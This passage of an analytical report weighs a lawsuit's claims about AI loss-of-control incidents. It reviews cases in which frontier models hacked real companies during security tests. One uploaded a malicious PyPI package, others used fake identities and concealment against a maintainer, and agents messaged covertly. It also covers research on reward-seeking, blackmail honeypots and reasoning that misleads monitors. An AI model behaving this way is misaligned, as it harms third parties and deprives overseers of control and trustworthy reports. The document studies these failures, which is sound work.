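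The false tip is weaker support for a cap on future models because Haiku 4.5 wrote it. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models and was well behind the company's best at the time. Rules about when agents may send anything to a public authority would do more than a cap to prevent another false tip.

### Georgia's vote count data

The Georgia allegation has the least support. The plaintiffs say that an agent bypassed a paywall to reach the state's vote count data, citing only a Reuters story of 25 October. The story's headline names Anthropic's Claude and describes the data as "Behind Paywall", but its web address describes the material as "public" and credits Axios with the original report.

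Public data can sit behind a paywall, for instance if anyone may get a copy of a record for a fee. In that case Claude would have taken the data without paying but would not have exposed a secret. The address also refers to "voter information", whereas the headline and the plaintiffs refer to vote counts, which are totals that officials publish after an election. Voter information might mean details about individuals, which would make the incident more serious even if the state sold the same list to others.

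Neither the allegation nor the headline states what task Claude was doing, who had set it, how Claude got around the paywall, or whether the paywall belonged to the state or to a private company. If a user had asked Claude to get the data without paying, the case would be closer to misuse than to loss of control. The method also matters because some paywalls only cover text that the website has already sent to the reader's browser, and a program can read that text without breaking into anything. Getting past others requires stealing a password or forging a payment.

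The plaintiffs allege only that the agent accessed "vote count data." They do not allege that it changed a count or interfered with an election, although readers may infer tampering because the phrase appears in a list of cyberattacks.

### Dozens, then hundreds, then thousands

The plaintiffs present these four cases as examples of the much larger number of "autonomous cyberattacks and similar 'loss of control' events" that several of the companies were reportedly investigating. "Similar 'loss of control' events" could include a false tip or an avoided fee, but the sentence listing the four cases begins "These attacks included", which leaves out that broader category. Reuters, in Claims Journal, similarly describes the lawsuit as citing models that "autonomously attacked government websites". That description fits the Medicare case well but not the Philadelphia case.

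Each of the four cases has a footnote, but the sentence with the totals does not, so readers cannot tell which report the plaintiffs mean, which companies were investigating or what they were counting.

Several counts of incidents had appeared by the time of the filing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman reported another on 9 September, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) added more the next day. The largest count came from Transluce's data.

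| Figure | What it counts | Who counted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Actions by two models during security tests in July | UK AI Security Institute, in Axios | The models tried to compromise real people and organisations |
| More than 10 | Previously undisclosed websites that agents used for messages | Six groups of investigators, in Satter and Seetharaman | Agents communicated without permission |
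| At least 14 | Websites with likely agent activity | Swarmchasers, an online group, in Axios | Agents posted on the sites |
| Thousands | Agents on one wiki | Reuters, in Axios | Agents traded answers to a timed test |
| Tens of thousands | Requests through one web-address scanner | Transluce, in Slashdot | Agents apparently tried to get around access limits |

The figures in the thousands count agents or requests. Thousands of agents swapping answers on one wiki count as a single incident, as does the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. Satter and Seetharaman write that the unauthorised messaging "falls short of hacking" and in some ways looks more like spam. It was still a failure of control, and they report that OpenAI kept it quiet for months. None of these counts supports a claim of thousands of separate cyberattacks, though someone reading paragraph 1 quickly could believe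 there were that many.

The plaintiffs may have had another report in mind, perhaps about the companies' internal reviews, but the number of events under investigation would depend heavily on what a company chose to investigate. OpenAI has confirmed it is conducting a large review of what it calls "misaligned model activity". According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), most of the activity reviewed by late September was routine research, in which agents read public web pages to answer questions. The company said its agents had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and had accessed Census Bureau data. It found no use of the regulator's credentials and no access to non-public information there.

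OpenAI also warned that notifying an organisation does not mean a security incident took place. It may only have found a design flaw or weakness that the organisation would want to fix. This policy is sensible, because organisations would rather hear too much than too little, but it makes the number of notifications a poor measure of harm.

Near misses further complicate the count. Transluce found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence that it had affected the site or the department's databases. Such attempts are worth recording because one that fails against one website may succeed against a weaker one. The UK institute's figure also includes attempts to compromise people and organisations, whether or not they succeeded. Counting failures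 and successes together is fine for measuring how often agents misbehave, but measuring how often they cause harm requires separating the two.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whose agents they have found. Transluce reported further activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at government websites in five states, including California and Texas, but said that some of it was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Some agents had used sites in unintended ways or violated the sites' usage policies. That would matter to a website's owner, but much ordinary automated browsing also fits this description.

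The companies' totals are probably still too low, so it would be a mistake to rely on them alone. OpenAI had published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by late September, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports another four on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Outside researchers had meanwhile found the New Mexico attempt and many of the message boards.

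Nobody can calculate what share of the events caused harm while the total counts agents, requests, websites and break-ins together. Altman said on 25 September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event OpenAI had seen. Of the four further cases in paragraph 1, only the Medicare intrusion is known to have exposed non-public data. If the plaintiffs' total is in the thousands, most of the events were probably unauthorised notes, failed probes and visits to public pages. The published evidence supports a far smaller number if the plaintiffs mean cyberattacks in the usual sense.

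## Break-ins during security tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta

During 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' systems while testers were measuring how well the models could hack. These incidents give the plaintiffs a stronger case against the three companies than paragraph 1, which contains little they can use against any company except OpenAI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite none of these break-ins in paragraphs 1 to 11 of the complaint. Hetzscholdt writes that the complaint describes agents manipulating test environments and reaching systems they were not supposed to reach. His main example is Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the plaintiffs mention the other cases in later paragraphs. The cases are public, and they help show whether the failure at OpenAI was limited to that company.

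### One testing company and an open connection

Most of the cases involve Irregular, a company that AI developers use to test their models' hacking skills. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. The usual filters are off, as they were in ExploitGym. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to hack their way onto the internet, the models in Irregular's exercises already had access because somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

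Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company noticed until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the AI labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic's instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. A model that came across a live website therefore had some reason to think it was part of the exercise.

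Anthropic found three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four.

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Most of those runs may have given it no reason to leave the exercise, so this fraction may understate how often Claude leaves when it has a reason.

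### Signs that the targets were real

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. It tried to break into its intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. It identified the website as real and attacked it anyway. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked the same company.

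Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic tested this by resampling: editing a transcript at a chosen point and rerunning the model from there. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had, but it hardly ever raised the question itself in the reruns.

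In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried to quit because the task was now impossible, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, and the people who built the test deserve much of the blame.

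The third model was an internal research model whose target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target, reached the internet and tested whether the internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived suspiciously quickly, so the model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, which it mistook for targets for other competitors. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

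In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped by itself, because it was the newest of the three models examined by then and the only one to do so. That reassurance ended when researchers re-ran the model from the same point and it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. However, when they gave it a working way to quit without penalty, it always gave up soon after finding that its target was down.

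### The package that Mythos 5 uploaded

The Claude Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. The model got onto the internet after about 30 actions, using credentials it had found in the exercise. It also found a document showing that someone at the fictional company would install a particular package from PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software written in Python. No package of that name existed, so Mythos 5 decided to publish one containing hidden code that would steal the company's credentials.

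The model immediately reasoned that if the repository were real, uploading the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and partly because the date, 2026, looked staged to it.

Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 further actions to publish the package. It needed an email address for PyPI, a phone number for the email providers it tried, and money for a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency before finding a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

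Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, which limited the harm. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Mythos 5 was preparing a second package when its time ran out.

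Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5's output had clearly identified only 1% as such. Seeing the evidence in context, after choosing a plan, apparently made the model much worse at interpreting that evidence.

A second experiment is more damaging to the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. Researchers re-ran the model from the point just before it committed to the upload, but made its surroundings look more real. The share of re-runs in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. If it had been acting on an honest belief that the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed what it did. It dropped the original route only when a message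 stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September the company withdrew that assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now sees two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, where a model keeps trying to finish the task even though somebody could get hurt.

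According to the assessment, each model worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal, an attempt to escape oversight or an effort to hide evidence. Anthropic considers the incidents more severe than the behaviour described in its earlier system cards, but of the same basic type.

The models may not have been candid, even though they were found to have hidden nothing. When researchers paused the transcript and questioned Mythos 5, it contradicted itself. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading.

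Mythos 5's reasoning could still mislead an overseer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's notes repeatedly described everything as simulated. With the notes removed, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic judged its own models and used AI to classify much of the evidence. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the most serious case, and it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

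### The British government's tests

Mythos 5 behaved worse in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the source of Axios's count of 19 unauthorised actions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks in late July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine runs were not fully independent, because later agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind.

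In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. So Anthropic's finding of no concealment applies only to its own four incidents.

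A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut the tests down within about an hour. However, AISI admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. Some of the instructions also contained an error that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That probably encouraged the agents to break the rules, but AISI says that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

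### What Meta, Google and SpaceX have disclosed

Meta confirmed its case, which reportedly involved the model Muse Spark 1.1, on 5 August. Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Meta says the model exploited a security weakness in another organisation's service, much as other companies' models had done (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Reuters report in The Star, 2026).

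In the statement quoted by Reuters, Meta does not say whether the model noticed that its target was real. Nor does it mention a claim by an unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. If that is true, the model did more than read data without authorisation. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Those questions are fair because Meta remains responsible for its model even when it hires an outside tester.

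Google's case happened in May but became public only on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Gemini was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In the Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had entered three websites that it thought were part of the test. It got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it had found in a public repository.

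Adkins said that Gemini stopped in all three cases when it realised that the companies were real. That is much better behaviour than Opus 4.7's, if Google's account is complete. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. Google's own conduct was less impressive. It learned of the break-ins at the end of July and decided that it did not need to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic were by then publishing theirs.

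None of these disclosures involves a SpaceX model. Sabin names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as developers whose models were involved in such breaches. This is only weak evidence that SpaceX's models behave better, because Anthropic found its incidents only after a large search and Google said nothing about its own for weeks.

| Company | Model | Setting | Cause of real-world access | Known harm |
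|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Irregular's exercise, four runs | Connection left open; real company with a similar name | User data taken, an account deleted |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Irregular's exercise | Connection left open | Malicious package on 15 systems, one company's database entered |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Irregular's exercise | Connection left open; target shut down | Outside systems entered, files downloaded |
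| Anthropic | Early Opus 4.6 | Irregular's exercise | Connection left open; quit command broken | Administrator access, one person's information read |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's tests | Internet access allowed on purpose | None found; attempts to deceive real people |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, reportedly | Irregular's exercise | Connection left open | One organisation entered, its systems reportedly changed |
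| Google | Gemini | Irregular's exercise | Connection left open; real company with the same name | Three companies entered, reportedly no data taken |
| SpaceX | None named | None named | None named | No comparable case in these disclosures |

### Human error or a failure to stop

Many commentators blame the people who set up the tests. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented. Bri Kopecki, an engineer quoted by IBM, said, "This is not evil AI." The law firm Lowenstein says that the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases had different causes, that none happened in ordinary commercial use, and that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong remedy.

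Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, and its experiments show that a working quit command or a clear prohibition would probably have stopped some of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for outside testers. They must normally run tests without internet access, check before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor the model as it works. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection turns out to be open and the statement "You do not have internet access" is therefore false.

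An open connection explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it continued after clear signs that it had left the exercise. A human tester who had to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number would surely have asked someone whether this was still part of the exercise. The British case is also hard to attribute to a faulty connection, because the institute had intended the internet to be available. Even Google, whose model reportedly behaved best, said the events showed the importance of training models "to act responsibly".

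Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the incidents at Google and the other labs, so the Anthropic, Meta and Google break-ins are closer to one failure of containment than to several. They are stronger evidence about the models, because the three companies trained their models separately and all three companies' models attacked real systems when the same mistake made it possible. That supports the plaintiffs' argument about a shared defect better than anything in paragraph 1.

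Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. But in its own experiments, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs when given simulated software and data-engineering jobs that were impossible to finish within the rules. Claude Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, tried in none.

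The results of a simulated hacking exercise less clearly support the plaintiffs' claim in paragraph 6 that the risks will only rise with capability. Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21% of runs, Mythos 5 in 82% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, so the newest model did better than Mythos 5 but still worse than the oldest. The percentages are rough because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did severe harm only when they had concluded that their surroundings were fake, which was true in this experiment.

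## Whether developers understand and control their models

In paragraphs 5 and 6, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that the companies do not fully understand their models. They also allege that the companies know both that the models do not consistently act as intended and that there is "no reliable method to control" them.

Limited understanding, inconsistent behaviour and a lack of control are different problems, and each needs its own evidence. For example, developers may fully understand how a model works and still be unable to control it.

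The plaintiffs cite no model evaluations for these claims. Paragraphs 5 and 6 have no footnotes, and those elsewhere in the opening paragraphs cite news stories, company documents and executives' statements. The omission is strange because the companies' own research would have supported much of what the plaintiffs allege.

### How training produces behaviour

A language model is a network containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. The network converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In the first stage of training, the developer has the network predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the weights after each error. Nobody picks the individual weights. After this stage, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a story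 in which a machine turns against its makers.

The developer then turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations that show the desired behaviour. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs.

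The developer therefore chooses the examples and the scoring, but different habits can earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked correct as long as the coin stayed there.

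To fix a fault in a model, its developer usually has to change the training examples or the scoring, train it again, and check that it has learned the intended behavior, whereas a programmer can look for the line that causes a fault in ordinary software.

### What developers can see inside a model

The plaintiffs are right that the companies do not fully understand their models. Anthropic has introduced its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

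Both companies have since made complete understanding less of a priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure its progress. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to concentrate on explaining models fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Neither team seems to expect full understanding soon, though they have not shown that it is impossible.

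Still, models are no longer complete black boxes, because researchers can see some of what happens inside them. Anthropic has built a tool called an NLA that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. It can reveal that a model is processing a situation as a possible test, even when the model's written output doesn't mention this. Anthropic also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool were better at finding the root cause than agents using other methods, and they didn't need the data that had caused the problem. But the researchers had planted that fault, so they could check the agents' answers against a known cause, which they would not have for a fault that arose by accident.

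Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

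If Cammarata is right, models are far easier to understand than most researchers believed three years ago. He calls his view a working hypothesis, though, and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, but thinks at least some of the work should carry over. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not show a developer how a model will behave after three days on an impossible task, because that depends on how enormous numbers of neurons act together in a situation that nobody may have tried.

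Developers also miss abilities that they could have measured from the outside. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the relevant test did not exist yet.

### Models that work for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether a model does what its developer wants or only what it thinks its grader will reward, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The paper explains that reward-seeking is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore set up conflicts between what the grader wants and what someone else wants.

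The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of programming while users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse, and both then wrote code.

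The "grader gap" is how often the copy whose grader likes the style uses it, minus how often the copy whose grader dislikes it does. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A positive gap means that the copies tend to follow the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that they tend to follow the other party's.

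The gap tended to grow during training. When the researchers set users, developers and a fictional European regulation against one another, without the grader, the gaps stayed small. So reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to its grader specifically, not to authority in general.

The late version's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's had depended on this only slightly. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool it needed to finish its task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

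Højmark and colleagues also checked their measure on models whose behavior they already knew. Redwood Research had trained an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tasks. This model's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. These results are good evidence that the method detects something real. But o3 dates from 2025, and these versions had not had the safety training that a finished product gets, so the experiment is better evidence of what reinforcement learning tends to do than of how often customers will encounter the problem.

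Newer models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its surroundings offered a way to exploit the scoring, and this sometimes changed its behavior. These results fit the trend in o3, although a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

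Anthropic's researchers have also published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. In August, Anthropic said that its earlier system cards had already described the biased reasoning and recklessness behind that summer's break-ins. The plaintiffs can therefore easily show that Anthropic, at least, knew its models did not always act as intended.

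Most of these measurements come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they are weaker evidence about the other three companies.

### What a test built to tempt a model can show

Google's results for its newest major model are more reassuring. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

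Researchers call such a test a honeypot. They give the model a goal and an opportunity to achieve it unethically, then observe what it does. In Anthropic's best-known example, the model reads a company's e-mails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

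That figure is almost no evidence of how often Claude blackmailed its users, because the researchers had removed most of its other options and supplied a motive, a secret and a deadline, which rarely come together in an office. Like a crash test, the experiment shows what happens in a particular situation and lets researchers compare models, but it doesn't measure how often that situation occurs.

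Honeypots also look rather like fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Honeypot results are still relevant because a model can also mistake real life for an exercise, as Claude Mythos 5 did before it uploaded its malicious package.

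A good test result has limits too. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test or expected a grader to reward good behaviour. Tests can also easily miss rare failures. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or up to 3,000 failures across a million similar tasks. This estimate applies only to situations like the one tested.

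Google's result is decent evidence that Argon has no strong, general tendency to undermine its overseers, but it cannot rule out a rare tendency or one that appears only in conditions Google did not think of. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) partly recognises this by listing the key assumptions behind the company's assessment of loss-of-control risks.

### How well alignment training works

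Developers have succeeded in reducing particular kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues investigated the cause of the blackmail problem and concluded that Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The models had seen few examples of how to behave when they could use tools and act on their own, so they fell back on what they had learned from the text they were first trained on.

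The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, test scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
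| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting. In these examples the AI is never tempted, uses no tools and only advises a person in a difficult position, but what it learned carried over to situations in which it had to act. This took about one twenty-eighth as much material as the larger set of direct examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate went back up to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

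Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories were related to blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller model. Otherwise, a developer could teach a model good behaviour early on and then erase it while making the model more capable.

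Training directly on scenarios like the honeypot test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. In one respect this is worse than skipping the training, because the fault remains and the developer loses a warning sign of it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a review of research papers from those two months, makes the same point about the test becoming less useful as a warning.

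Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. However, Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling that test, and it also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. One incident doesn't prove that the training failed to generalise, but it does show that a perfect score on the blackmail test is weak evidence that a model will be honest when filling in a web form.

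The later models are better evidence of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored perfectly, even though Anthropic did not train it on those scenarios, and it misbehaved much less than Sonnet 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training, which substantially reduced misbehaviour. The experiments also show that the process is indirect, since two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

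In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, then proposed and tested training methods. Their best methods significantly reduced the faults and held up on a test they had not optimised for, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The results suggest that once researchers can measure a fault, they can often reduce it with fairly little effort. But all ten faults already had public tests, whereas nobody had a benchmark for agents leaving one another notes in folder names before OpenAI's agents began doing it.

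Lindsey, whose team is at the same company as Kutasov's, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The plaintiffs could not have used this, as he published it three weeks after they sued. Both his account and the May results can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training generalizes well and some does not. They admit that they don't fully understand why the better methods work, and a developer in that position has to find out by testing what a model has learned.

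More importantly, Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. The plaintiffs' main incident, at OpenAI in July, was much closer to that kind of cheating than to blackmail, so the most impressive reductions in misbehaviour are for a different fault.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Even if training cannot remove every fault, a developer can watch for misbehaviour and stop it. One of the best ways is to monitor the model's chain of thought, which often shows what the model is planning, but this works only if the model writes the relevant reasoning there.

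Google discovered by accident how easily training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable sign of cheating. In one run, it mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage from Google's report that Cheng quotes. By the end, words associated with cheating had become 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that suggest cheating had become 26% more common in the model's solutions.

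The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the features that Google measured are a fair guide to the total number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Monitoring only the model's reasoning would have shown a big improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed at about the same level. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts. Dragan and Popa cite the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy is sensible, and Google deserves credit for finding the problem and publishing it. The episode also shows that a developer can unintentionally weaken one of its own safeguards.

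Written reasoning may be getting less useful even without such mistakes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. This is awkward for OpenAI, which made monitoring written reasoning a large part of its response to that attack.

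Developers may be able to make up for the loss by monitoring a model's internal activity directly, and Lindsey wants his team to improve and deploy tools that do this. These tools do not depend on the model writing anything down, but no one yet knows whether they will become good enough soon enough.

### Unreliable or uncontrollable

The plaintiffs say that no "reliable" method of control exists. That is true if "reliable" means that the method never fails, but aircraft and medicines would not meet that standard either.

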